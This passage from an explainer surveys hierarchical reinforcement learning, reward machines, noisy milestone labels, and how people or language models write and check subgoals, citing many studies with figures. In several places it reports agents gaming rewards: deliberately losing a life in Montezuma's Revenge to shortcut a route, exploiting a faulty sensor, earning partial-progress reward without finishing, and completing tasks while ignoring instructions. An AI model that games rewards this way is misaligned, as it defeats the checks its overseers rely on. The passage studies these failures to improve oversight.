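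In simulated houses, the full method reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90 per cent of the time, while the success of earlier methods fell quickly with distance. Combining several networks raised success by 10 to 20 per cent on goals at least ten steps away. Without the probability forecasts, the agent did worse than one that moved at random. In houses it had not trained in, the agent with the planner reached almost 80 per cent of goals ten steps away but 40 per cent of those 20 steps away. Without the planner, it reached less than 20 per cent of goals ten steps away and almost none of those 20 steps away.

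A program can also sometimes detect wormholes by checking that no direct distance is longer than a detour through a third place (the *triangle inequality*). If the courier's network correctly estimates that the third doorway is 50 steps from the eighth, but its other estimates imply that going back to the second doorway and through the wormhole takes only 14, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured the size of such contradictions in several trained agents. The averages were between 0.002 and 3.1 steps when all three distances were short, but between 575 and 588 steps over all combinations of places. The paper's planner penalises long links instead of banning them, because a strict limit can leave some places with no route.

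Planners that invent their subgoals may also choose states that don't exist. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) describes agents that commit to a series of imagined subgoals that is "too good to be true". It adds an evaluator that learns to treat impossible targets as infinitely far away, so the planner drops them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares this evaluator to a firewall, but notes that it can also misjudge which targets are feasible unless its training guards against such errors.

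### Why distant goals mislead the manager

Recent work suggests that the manager is the weaker level. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines HIQL, an agent that learns from recorded data and uses one value function for both levels. HIQL succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time on many of eight difficult maze tasks. When the researchers kept the worker but replaced the manager with a program that always set the next cell on the shortest path as the subgoal, the success rate rose to around 90 per cent.

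This is encouraging for oversight because it suggests that a worker can do well with correct subgoals even when its own manager is poor. But the program knew the whole maze and gave the worker only nearby subgoals. A human checker would seldom have a complete map, and approving a manager's proposals doesn't help if none of them are good.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a simple model in *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* to show why distant goals are harder to reach. An agent on a line must move towards a goal, and each distance estimate has a random error whose standard deviation is proportional to the distance. If that standard deviation is 10 per cent of the distance, a courier 100 steps from the desk will often choose the wrong direction. Without a hierarchy, the courier compares a step forward, which leaves 99 steps,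 with a step back, which leaves 101. The true difference is 2, but the difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 14, so the courier goes the wrong way 44 per cent of the time.

A manager that chooses between doorways ten steps ahead and ten steps behind compares 90 with 110. The noise is about the same but the true difference is now 20, so it errs only 8 per cent of the time. The worker compares 9 steps with 11 and also errs 8 per cent of the time. Together they take the wrong step about 15 per cent of the time. In general, the manager's error rate is

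Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1)))

where T is the distance to the goal, k the distance to the subgoal, σ the relative error and Φ the normal distribution function. What matters is T/k, the number of subgoals left. If the desk were 1,000 steps away and the doorways still ten steps apart, the manager would be back at 44 per cent. As in the earlier sum about interrupting options, treating all errors as independent probably exaggerates the problem.

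Over a long route, small differences in this error rate can greatly change the number of decisions an agent needs. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that this number is proportional to the distance if the agent drifts steadily towards its goal, but to the square of the distance if it has no drift and wanders at random. A courier with a constant 15 per cent chance of going the wrong way would complete a 100-step route in about 140 decisions. At 44 per cent it would need about 900, and at 50 per cent about 10,000, assuming a wall behind its starting point.

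The agent may also never arrive. *Planner-Admissible Graph-PDE Value Extensions for Sparse Goal-Conditioned Planning* (2026) considers a planner that always takes the move with the best estimated value on a fixed map. From any starting point, the planner either reaches the goal or loops forever. It is certain to reach the goal if, at each place it passes through, the errors in the estimates are small enough compared with the gap between the best move and the alternatives, regardless of errors elsewhere on the map.

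Ahn and colleagues found reversals of this kind in trained agents. Along a nearly optimal route, the value should rise as the goal gets closer. HIQL's values did rise near the goal, but farther away they often fell, which trains the manager to avoid subgoals that lie in the right direction. On four datasets, HIQL had 71–91 per cent of comparisons in the right order. Updating the manager's values over jumps of 15 or 20 steps instead of one increased this to 89–97 per cent, and success rates rose from 2–28 per cent to 37–79 per cent. Raising the discount factor alone did not achieve this. In the task with a 2 per cent success rate, HIQL already had 91 per cent of comparisons in the right order, so even a few reversals may be enough to make a long route fail.

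Fixed jumps only postpone the problem because, as *Transitive RL* (2025) notes, they shorten the horizon by a constant factor. *Transitive RL* instead builds long distances out of shorter ones, using the triangle inequality. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, object that choosing the best halfway point among noisy estimates brings back overestimation. They halve each recorded trip repeatedly and train the shortest pieces first. A 100-step trip then takes seven rounds of combining instead of up to 100 successive updates. This follows only recorded routes, so they added a second training objective to find shorter ones. On the five hardest tasks in a standard benchmark, the average score rose from 55 for the best earlier method to 64.

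Zhang and colleagues go further and remove the value function from the manager's choice of subgoal. In a large maze, HIQL's subgoals often led into dead ends or through walls. Their manager instead learns from recorded trips which states tend to come next on the way to a given goal, and proposes similar ones. It beat earlier methods on a range of tasks, particularly mazes. They don't claim that its errors are independent of distance, since its proposals may also get worse on long tasks or where data is scarce. SHARSA, from Park and colleagues, is a compromise that draws several candidate subgoals from a model of the recorded data and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The optimizer's curse still applies, but only among subgoals that resemble the data.

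Distance to the goal affects the policy as well as the values. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) finds that as the horizon grows, a policy's actions carry less information about its goal, and the policy comes to rely on irrelevant features of its surroundings. A courier with this fault might turn left at the grey door whatever its orders, because most recorded trips did. If its subgoals are too far apart, a checker may approve the right doorway, but that subgoal may have little effect on what the worker does.

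## How does a reward machine spell out the milestones of a task?

In most of the methods so far, the agent chose its own subgoals. A person can instead write the milestones and their order into the reward. A *reward machine* is a finite-state automaton, like a small flow chart, that tracks which milestones have been reached and gives reward based on them. People can read the chart before training starts. But a separate program has to detect when each milestone is reached, and that program is often the weaker part.

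### Fetching coffee without stepping on the plants

Suppose the courier robot has to fetch coffee from a counter, bring it to an office and never step on the plants. The reward cannot depend on the robot's position alone, because reaching the office should be rewarded only if the robot has been to the counter first. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same task as its running example.

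Their machine has two working states, "no coffee" and "has coffee", and starts in "no coffee". When the robot reaches the counter, the machine moves to "has coffee". When the robot then reaches the office, the machine gives a reward of 1 and the run ends. Stepping on a plant in either state ends the run with a reward of 0. Anything else leaves the state unchanged and also gives a reward of 0.

In its simple form, a reward machine consists of a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of final states F and two rules. If the machine is in state u and the set of events σ has just occurred, δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state and δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward. The events come from the *labelling function* L, which takes the robot's situation s, its action a and its new situation s′, and returns the named events that occurred. Each step therefore runs as follows:

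σ = L(s, a, s′), then r = δᵣ(u, σ) and u′ = δᵤ(u, σ)

Here are two runs of the coffee task:

| Run | Events, step by step | Machine state after each step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | office, none, coffee, none, office | no coffee, no coffee, has coffee, has coffee, end | 1 |
| Failed | coffee, none, plant | has coffee, has coffee, end | 0 |

In the successful run, the first visit to the office pays nothing because the machine is still in "no coffee".

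The agent's value function must now depend on the machine's state as well as the robot's situation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a spot ten steps from the office is worth 0.904 if the robot has coffee. Without coffee, the robot must first walk 15 steps to the counter and then 25 to the office, so the same spot is worth 0.669.

A reward machine tracks what has happened, so it can reward a milestone only once. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for fetching coffee. If the robot earned this whenever it stood at the counter, ten visits would earn as much as a delivery. Instead, the robot gets the 0.1 only when the machine moves from "no coffee" to "has coffee", so a second visit earns nothing. This works only if the machine cannot return to "no coffee" without a penalty. In one machine from *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), losing a key carries a penalty of 0.1,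 which cancels the reward for picking it up.

A reward machine has finite memory, so it can count three deliveries by using a state for each, but it cannot count without limit. It can still express sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions.

### Three ways to learn from the machine

A standard learning method can treat each combination of situation and machine state as one larger state. This works but wastes experience. For example, if the courier reaches the office without coffee, it learns only that the office is a poor place to look for coffee.

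Toro Icarte and colleagues use *counterfactual experience* to help the agent learn more from each step. The agent has the machine's rules, so it can calculate what the same step would have earned from every other machine state, and it trains on those imagined steps too. The courier can then learn from the wasted visit to the office how to finish a delivery once it has coffee. They prove that this method converges to the best policy if the agent stores a separate value for every combination of environment state and machine state and keeps trying every action everywhere. The method requires one update per machine state at every step.

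The second method, hierarchical learning, trains one option for each transition in the reward machine. The option for moving from "no coffee" to "has coffee" earns a bonus when that transition happens, and a higher-level policy chooses which transition to attempt next. If the task is to deliver both coffee and mail, this policy uses its value estimates to choose which to collect first. An error in those estimates can send the courier on a detour, but the reward machine still counts the task as complete only when both have been delivered.

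However, the option method can miss the best policy, because each option learns to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. Suppose one coffee counter is 4 steps from the agent and 16 from the office, while another is 7 steps from the agent and 6 from the office. The option leads the agent to the nearer counter, so the delivery takes 20 steps instead of 13. The higher level can't correct this, because both counters trigger the same transition. A designer could give each counter its own event and machine state, but that makes the machine longer.

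Toro Icarte and colleagues saw the same problem in a simulated robot that had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. When trained with counterfactual experience, the robot slowed down before each turn and completed about nine laps. When trained with options, it ran into each turn at full speed, overshot, and completed about six. Both methods reached the turn in the same machine state but with different exit states, because the exit state includes the robot's speed. The option method did best on a straight course with several markers, where hurrying to the next marker is close to the best plan. It reached the end in under 90 steps, while counterfactual experience was unreliable and took 120 in some runs.

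The third method, automated shaping, derives extra rewards from the reward machine. It first calculates the value each machine state would have if every transition took one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, "has coffee" has a value of 1 and "no coffee" has a value of 0.9. It then converts these values into small extra rewards at each step, using a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

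After shaping, the courier receives a reward of 0.09 for each step without coffee and 0.9 for stepping on a plant. An auditor who checked these rewards one by one would probably report a fault that isn't there. Receiving 0.09 a step forever is also worth 0.9 after discounting, and shaping adds exactly 0.9 to the discounted total of every course of action from the start, so their ranking stays the same. In grid worlds, shaping sped up ordinary learning and counterfactual experience but not the option method. It did not help in tasks with continuous movement.

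### What an auditor can check

An auditor can follow every path through the coffee machine's chart and confirm that no reward comes before the coffee and that reaching a plant always ends the run. A program can do this for larger charts. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) compares two machines by listing the shortest event sequences that complete each one, up to 15 events long, and checking that the lists match. One of the two must be a machine the auditor already trusts, but a person only has to write it once.

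The auditor can also look for missing events. The reward machine for the coffee task has no event for a spill, so a robot that spills the coffee and arrives with an empty cup still earns the full reward.

The chart does not show whether the "coffee" event is detected correctly. In the simulated office, this event occurs when the robot stands on a particular square, and the simulator then gives it the coffee, so the label is always right. A real robot would need a camera or a weight sensor. If that sensor responds to any cup, the state called "has coffee" means "has a cup", but the chart would look the same. The labelling function is the completion test for every milestone in the machine, so an auditor has to check separately that its labels match what actually happened.

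### When the labels are wrong

A wrong label does lasting damage because the reward machine's state depends on past labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one spot that holds pyrite, it estimates a 60 per cent chance of gold. If it counts anything above 50 per cent as gold, digging there moves its reward machine to "has gold", and the machine's state is wrong from then on.

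Li and colleagues show that keeping a probability for each machine state and updating it after every label can also go badly wrong, because repeated readings of the same thing tend to share the same error. Suppose the robot digs ten times at a spot with a 30 per cent chance of gold. If it treats the digs as independent, its estimated probability of having gold rises to 97 per cent, although the true chance is still 30 per cent. They warn that such mistakes can lead to dangerous outcomes. They instead train a model to predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn that ten digs in one place are little better than one.

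Parac and Ardon measured how quickly small label errors add up. Their simulated agent had to visit six coloured shapes on a small grid, taking red before blue and blue before green. They flipped each label with a fixed probability, and compared an agent that treated every label as correct with one that kept a probability for each machine state.

| Labels flipped | Runs where trusting labels gave a wrong machine state | Success when trusting labels | Success with probabilities |
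|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 98% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 84% | 91% |
| 2% | 46% | 55% | 79% |
| 5% | 75% | 16% | 52% |

Here, even a labelling function that was right 98 per cent of the time nearly halved the success rate of the agent that relied on it.

The second agent did better partly because it used facts about the task. Every object on the grid has both a colour and a shape, so a report of "red" with no shape is probably a mistake. In the worked example, the agent stays 94 per cent sure that it has not reached a red object after such a report. If the report is "red" and "circle", it becomes 84 per cent sure that it has reached one. The agent also needs to know how often each label is wrong, so someone has to label a sample correctly to measure the error rates. When the true error rate was 5 per cent and the agent assumed 10 per cent, it never succeeded.

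Random flips are also a fairly mild test, because an agent cannot seek them out. But if a sensor always reports coffee when the cup is empty, the agent gets the same undeserved reward every time and can learn to rely on it.

An agent can also learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) collect runs that ended in success, failure or neither, and search for a short machine that explains most of them. When the machine stops fitting new runs, the method learns another. They describe the noise by how often an event has happened when its sensor reports it. For rare events, this rate can be low even if the sensor is accurate. If the robot reaches the counter on one step in a hundred and the sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, half of its reports that the robot is there are false.

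With one noisy sensor, agents often did as well as those with handwritten reward machines, except on the harder tasks at the highest noise levels. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, the method was reliable only if at least about three quarters of their reports were true. When only half were true, it had not finished after 24 hours. Using a simple cut-off to decide which reports to accept worked well at 70 per cent when reports were 80 per cent reliable, but a cut-off of 90 per cent made learning impossible.

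*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous movement. Its agents again performed about as well as those with handwritten machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network for memory. But errors in the labels can produce a wrong machine that may look as tidy as a correct one. The 2024 version also assumes that the agent knows for certain whether each run succeeded, so it would not help on tasks whose final result nobody can judge.

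### Allowing every acceptable plan

Even with perfect labels, a reward machine can require a poor plan. If it requires the courier to fetch coffee before mail, the courier has to walk past the mail room to the counter and back, even when the opposite order is shorter.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, generate a reward machine that accepts every plan for a goal. A person first lists the high-level actions, with what each one requires and what it changes. In a Minecraft-like world, for example, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or from wood and grass in a toolshed. It can collect the materials in either order, so there are four sequences. A planning program finds all four, and the machine keeps a state for each partly completed sequence.

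The best policy under the permissive machine is provably at least as good, from every starting point, as the best policy under a machine built from any single plan, because the permissive machine allows everything a single plan allows. The policy is also the best possible overall if the list of actions is *adequate*, meaning that the quickest way to the goal passes through the milestones of some listed plan in order. For example, the list might not be adequate if the person forgot to include grass, because the machine would then never accept a rope bridge, however close the toolshed was.

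The experimental results matched the theory. On one map, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem. The permissive agent chose the gem and finished in 60 steps. An agent whose machine required a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps. Another, whose machine required an iron bridge, had still not learned to finish after ten million training steps. But permissive agents learned more slowly, especially on this task, because they had more plans to explore.

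Allowing more plans also leaves more to check, because the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. An auditor would therefore often do better to read the list of actions than the machine. The machine allows every plan that meets the goal as written, including any that the building manager would have rejected but did not think to exclude. The extra plans also add options that the top-level estimate could overrate.

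### Machines written by language models

Writing a reward machine by hand takes expertise, so researchers now use language models to write them. Creus Castanver and colleagues had GPT-4o write the machine, the Python code for its labelling function and a short instruction for each state. A second model criticised each draft, and a person could intervene. In a Minecraft-like game where the agent had to gather wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond, an agent with such a machine learned the whole sequence, while the same agent without it made almost no progress.

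People intervened in three of the seven groups of tasks. One reward machine had no transition for dropping a key after picking it up. Another gave too few intermediate rewards, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On the robot-arm tasks, the events were right but the rewards were wrong, and the robot learned to grasp an object without moving it where it should go. A careful reader could have found the missing transition in the chart, but the wrong rewards would have been harder to spot without watching what the robot learned.

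Nobody corrected the 1,000 reward machines generated for a further set of tasks, and a language model judged whether they were right. Larger models wrote correct machines more often. Mistral-Small was better at writing a valid machine than at writing the labelling code.

Parac and Ardon measured both parts by asking Gemma-4-31B, an open model, to write ten reward machines for each of 12 tasks and comparing them with an expert's.

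| What the model had to do | Machines matching the expert's |
|---|---|
| Use the expert's events, write one machine per sub-task | 120 of 120 |
| Choose its own events, write one machine per sub-task | 114 of 120 |
| Use the expert's events, write the whole machine at once | 87 of 120 |

All six failures in the second row were malformed machines, such as ones with two possible next states for the same event. A program can detect such errors. Most failures in the third row came from three robot-arm tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, and the model failed these tasks every time.

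The same model then served as the labelling function for images from the simulated robot arm. Its answers were right 99 per cent of the time about whether a cube was in a drawer, but only 75 per cent about whether the drawer was open and 59 per cent about whether a window was fully open. The window was fully open in 36 per cent of images, so always answering "no" would have been right 64 per cent of the time.

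To measure the effect of these errors, Parac and Ardon trained agents with the expert's machines and the model's labels. When the task was to open the drawer and the window, an agent that treated the labels as certain succeeded 59 per cent of the time. One that kept probabilities succeeded 98 per cent of the time, the same as with perfect labels. The machine helped because it encoded the fact that a locked drawer cannot open, so a false report of an open drawer could not complete the task while the drawer was locked.

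When the task was to close and lock both, the agent with probabilities succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent with perfect labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92 per cent with the same faulty labels, so the damage also depends on the learning algorithm. All these agents learned from fixed recordings, so they had less opportunity to seek out situations where the labels fail than an agent that explores for itself.

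## Who writes and checks the milestones in practice, and how well?

Language models can now write an agent's milestones and judge whether it has reached them, so developers can train on milestones that no person has looked at. Several recent systems for web, phone and household tasks work this way. Older systems gave people more to do, and together they cover all four points at which a person can step in: writing the list, approving the next subgoal, testing whether the agent reached it, and judging the route.

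### An expert who looks at subgoals before steps

Imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert. In a common version called DAgger, the agent acts first, and the expert then labels each step with the action the agent should have taken. For the courier, that means 100 labels for one failed delivery. Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018) reduced this work in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* by having the expert look at the subgoals first.

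The expert first checks whether the whole task succeeded, and does nothing more if it did. If the task failed, the expert names the right subgoal at every point where the agent chose one. The expert then goes through the run in order and marks each stretch as a pass or a fail, stopping if the agent chose a wrong subgoal. If a stretch fails, the expert labels its individual steps. Everything before that stretch went well, so these labels cover situations the agent needs to handle.

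Suppose the courier picks the right doorway in room four but leaves through a side exit by mistake, and the delivery fails. The expert names the right doorway for each of the courier's ten choices, checks the first four crossings, and labels the ten steps of the fourth. This takes 24 judgements, compared with 100 for labelling every step.

Le and colleagues also proved limits on the expert's total work. They assume that the agent starts with a finite set of candidate policies, one of which matches the expert. It acts by majority vote among the candidates and discards those that voted for a mistake. Each mistake removes at least half of them, so an agent with 1,024 candidates makes at most ten mistakes. Multiplying the number of mistakes by the cost of correcting one gives the limit on the total. Apart from the check on every run's final result, which both methods need, the limit for the hierarchical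 method divided by the limit for ordinary DAgger is at most

(naming all the subgoals + checking every stretch + labelling one stretch) / (labelling the whole run)

If naming a subgoal, checking a stretch and labelling a step each take one unit of work, the courier example needs (10 + 10 + 10)/100, or 30 per cent, of the work of labelling every step. For a task of 10,000 steps split into 100 stretches of 100, the figure is 3 per cent. The saving is largest when the number of subgoals is close to the number of steps in each.

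These figures depend on checks taking little effort. Le and colleagues count a check as one unit because the checker looks only at where a stretch ended, such as whether a robot has reached the elevator. They also assume that the whole task succeeds if every subgoal is right and every stretch passes. This assumption would fail if a courier reached every doorway but the parcel got wet. Someone also has to judge the final result of every run, which is easy for a delivery but hard for a summary of a book the checker hasn't read.

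They tested the method in mazes of 16 rooms, with a new layout in every episode and pools of lava to avoid. The expert chose among five subgoals: the room to the north, south, east or west, or the target itself. The agent's success rate approached 100 per cent in fewer than 1,000 episodes, with far fewer step labels than ordinary DAgger. The agent needed most of these labels early, and once it could cross rooms reliably, the expert mainly corrected its choice of room.

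In a second version, the expert chooses the subgoals and the agent learns the steps by reinforcement learning. Le and colleagues tried this on the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, which takes more than 200 actions to complete. A person listed four subgoals (reach the stairs, get the key, return to the stairs, open the door) and supplied a simple detector for each. The detectors let a program do the rest of the labelling, so the person didn't need to know how to play the game. A hierarchical agent without this guidance largely failed to learn even the second subgoal, because it kept practising in situations that bad subgoals had led to.

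The researchers also had to limit the agent to one life per episode, because after getting the key it could deliberately lose a life and restart near the beginning instead of walking back. A person watching the run could see which route the agent took, but a detector at the stairs would not have distinguished between them.

### People who write the subgoals

A person can also write the list once and leave the rest to training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) did this for two practice games in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. To train marines, for example, a player must first build supply depots and then barracks. The researchers made a separate exercise for each of these steps. Next came an exercise in training marines with both buildings already in place, and then the full practice game.

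The completion test was a threshold on the agent's average reward in each exercise. Agents did not have to pass it, because one that never reached the threshold still moved on when it had used up its share of the training samples. Each exercise also started with the previous step already finished. The agent therefore practised building barracks from a position the designers had set up, and it had to continue from positions its own play had produced only in the full game.

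| Average score | Marines | Minerals and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with human-chosen subgoals, up to 10 million samples | 6.7 | 478.5 |
| Earlier agent without subgoals, 600 million samples | 3 | 3,978 |
| Later agent without subgoals, 10 billion samples | 123 | 5,055 |
| Human expert | 133 | 7,566 |

With the human-written subgoals, the agent needed much less training. It beat the earlier agent at training marines but did much worse at collecting resources. Xu and colleagues think this is because collecting resources depends on performing each skill very efficiently, while training marines mainly requires getting the steps in the right order. The agent still had to learn to carry out the subgoals well.

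The list was more useful for finding faults. Of five agents trained on the marines game, the best averaged 6.7 and the worst barely 0.1. The learning curves for the separate exercises showed that the worst agent had hardly learned to build barracks, so it could not train marines even if it had learned how. This would have been much harder to see from a single score for the whole game.

People can also supply the language for subgoals and let the agent choose which subgoals to set. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people solved tasks in a simulated 3-D world, with one person typing instructions and the other carrying them out. The tasks involved getting an apple from behind a gate that opens when a key of the right colour is on its sensor. The agent's worker learned to follow instructions by copying the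 second person. Its manager learned to give instructions by copying the first person and from reward for getting the apple.

The researchers froze the worker before they trained the manager. If they had trained the two together, an instruction such as "pick up the red key" might have come to mean something else. The frozen worker could follow only instructions like those people had given, so the manager's instructions stayed readable.

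The agent learned two harder tasks, with distracting objects, that an agent without a hierarchy did not learn. It learned none of the tasks from imitation alone or reward alone. In the harder tasks, the manager gave orders such as "Drop it" more often, perhaps to correct the worker's mistakes. A person could understand the manager's orders, but nobody had to approve them before the worker acted. The manager issued a new order every eight steps, whether or not the worker had finished the last one.

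### People who compare subgoals

Approving every subgoal takes a lot of time, so *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses occasional comparisons instead. A person picks the better of two subgoals the manager recently proposed, or says they are equally good. A neural network learns to predict these preferences, and its score becomes the manager's reward. The worker earns its reward only for reaching the subgoal, as in Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, so mistakes in the comparisons do not affect how it learns to reach a given subgoal.

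Zhou and colleagues expected people to prefer subgoals close to the final goal, even when the worker could not yet reach them. In one of their tasks, the agent starts in the bottom right room of four and has to reach the top right room, which is next door but accessible only through the other two. Without a distance limit, the manager soon set subgoals near the goal, which were little help to the worker. The researchers therefore limited the distance to each subgoal, using a network that estimates the number of steps. The limit grows as the worker gets better and shrinks if the worker starts to fail. With this limit, the subgoals followed the route through all four rooms.

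A few comparisons made a large difference. Without any, the agent took an average of 3,522 episodes to reach a 100 per cent success rate. With ten comparisons every 100 episodes, about 180 in total, it took 1,820. With 50 every 25 episodes, about 2,800 in total, it took 1,406. The extra 2,600 or so comparisons saved only another 414 episodes, compared with 1,702 for the first 180.

However, a program made the comparisons in most of these experiments. In five of the six tasks, it chose the subgoal that was closer to the goal in a straight line. When people made the comparisons, their choices differed from the program's 10 to 20 per cent of the time, though the program's choice was not always the better one. The network trained on the comparisons matched about 75 per cent of them in one task and 80 per cent in another.

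Agents trained on human comparisons learned about as fast as agents trained on comparisons from a program. But the test covered two tasks, with one training run per task for the human comparisons and five for the program's. The result suggests that people can provide the comparisons, but it doesn't show how reliably. The network's errors also expose the manager to the optimizer's curse, meaning it will tend to choose options that the network overrates.

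### Instructions at the start and ratings at the end

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had people describe what they wanted in ordinary sentences, which GPT-4o turned into reward code. The sentences covered both which subtask to choose and how to carry it out. For instance, a robot in a simulated kitchen had to move apples and eggs to the sink. It was meant to alternate between the two and to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg.

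The higher level's reward depends on the current state, the next option and the previous option. The lower level's reward depends on the state, the action and the current option. As in the coffee task, a reward based only on the current state and action can't express a rule such as "pick up something different from last time" unless the state records what was picked up last. When GPT-4o had to write an ordinary reward for this rule, it often used variables that did not exist.

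For each task and method, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards. A program rejected those that did not run or that used forbidden variables. The researchers trained agents on the rest and kept the agents that completed the task. None of these filters tested whether the agents followed the person's instructions, which the researchers measured afterwards with rewards they wrote by hand.

| Share of task-completing agents that followed the instructions as well as possible | Ordinary reward | Hierarchical reward |
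|---|---|---|
| Delivering rescue supplies | 12.5% | 69% |
| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Chopping vegetables in a set order | 10% | 93% |

The hierarchy therefore helped a great deal, but about a third of the agents in the first two tasks completed the work without fully following the instructions. Some of the faults would have been visible in the code. For example, the ordinary rewards for the stool applied the penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, so the robot had no reason to avoid the stool on the way.

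Thirty people then watched videos of agents from two of the tasks and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the agents followed the written instructions. The average rating for chopping in the right order was 4.47 with hierarchical rewards and 1.70 with ordinary ones. For the rescue task as a whole, the averages were 4.64 and 3.46.

Averages like these can hide bad agents. Only 54 per cent of the hierarchical agents in the rescue task, and 71 per cent in the chopping task, received a perfect score from all their raters. The raters judged the route, which the other systems mostly leave out, and people with no expertise could do this from a video. But they saw only finished agents, so their ratings had no effect on training.

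### Milestones that no person checks

Three methods from 2026 train language-model agents on milestones without any human checking during training. MiRA, by Wang and colleagues, trains agents for web tasks. ADMIRE, from *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026), trains phone agents. BEACON comes from *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*. The table compares each with reinforcement learning on the same model without milestones.

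| Method and task | Source of the milestones | What verifies them | Success without milestones | Success with milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA, websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| ADMIRE, phone apps | A language model, from successful runs | A text-matching program | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| BEACON, household tasks | Rules about changes in the simulator | The same rules | 72.8% | 91.4% |
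| BEACON, online shopping | Rules about page changes | The same rules | 56.8% | 75.6% |
| BEACON, science experiments | Signals built into the simulator | The simulator | 21.1% | 45.3% |

These comparisons are stricter than the headline figures. The milestones probably account for only about eight points of MiRA's rise from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent, because imitating example runs reached 30.9 per cent and an existing reinforcement learning method reached 35.1. BEACON, whose simulators report exactly what has happened, had the largest gains. The table doesn't prove that exact tests are the reason, because the tasks and models also differ.

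In MiRA, the researchers gave Gemini two worked examples for each type of website, and it wrote a list of subgoals for every task. Another trained model judged whether the whole task had succeeded, so even the final result did not need a person to check it.

A network learns to turn completed subgoals into a smooth measure of progress. If a successful run takes nine steps and reaches the first two of three subgoals at steps 2 and 4, its progress is 0.33 at step 2, 0.67 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, with even increases in between. The agent gets a bonus when its predicted progress rises and a penalty when it falls. This resembles the shaping that Toro Icarte and colleagues used with reward machines, but it lacks the strict guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

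Wang and colleagues also measured how well the subgoals matched real success. Of the runs that completed every subgoal, 79 per cent succeeded at the task. Only 60 per cent of successful runs had completed every subgoal, because the agent sometimes found another way. A checker who required every subgoal would therefore have rejected 40 per cent of the successful runs.

The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to whether a run succeeded than a strict pass or fail. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run has the higher share about 84 per cent of the time. This is good enough to help with training, but it would be a weak basis for approving a single important run.

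In **ADMIRE**, a language model writes the milestones only after the agent first succeeds at a task. It reads the successful run and extracts a short list, with entries such as "Search button clicked". When the agent finds a better route, such as searching instead of scrolling, the model updates the list to match.

To check a milestone, a program converts the milestone's text and a description of the agent's latest action into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the program counts the milestone as reached and moves on to the next. The program does not inspect the state of the phone, so a click that had no effect could still match.

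In successful runs, only the steps that reach a milestone earn a milestone reward. In failed runs, every step also earns a reward equal to the share of milestones reached. Removing this reward for partial progress hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. However, an agent can earn it without finishing the task, which makes gaming possible.

Zheng and colleagues also compared their adaptive milestones with a fixed list that people had written in advance. On Android phone tasks, their larger model succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time with the adaptive list and 41.4 per cent with the human one. On a second set of tasks, it did better with the human list, at 63.0 per cent against 61.1. The smaller model did better with the adaptive list on both sets. The human-written milestones were nearly as good, and the researchers think the human list fell behind because a fixed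 list may not match the best route the agent finds.

This flexibility weakens oversight. A person who writes a list of milestones decides in advance which routes count as progress, whereas ADMIRE takes its milestones from whatever attempts succeeded. If the agent reached the goal in a way its user would object to, the updated list could reward that behaviour. People rated the quality of the milestones in a separate evaluation but did not approve them before the agent trained on them.

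BEACON divides each run at the milestones and rewards every step in a completed stretch, and steps closer to the milestone get more. With the decay factor of 0.95 that the researchers used, a step ten places before the milestone earns about 60 per cent as much as the one that reaches it.

Milestones help because many failed runs contain useful work. During ordinary training on the household tasks, 39 to 47 per cent of runs reached at least one milestone but failed overall, and so earned no reward. With BEACON, the agent could learn from 82 per cent of runs, up from 24 per cent. Its success rate on the longest tasks was 92.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent without milestones.

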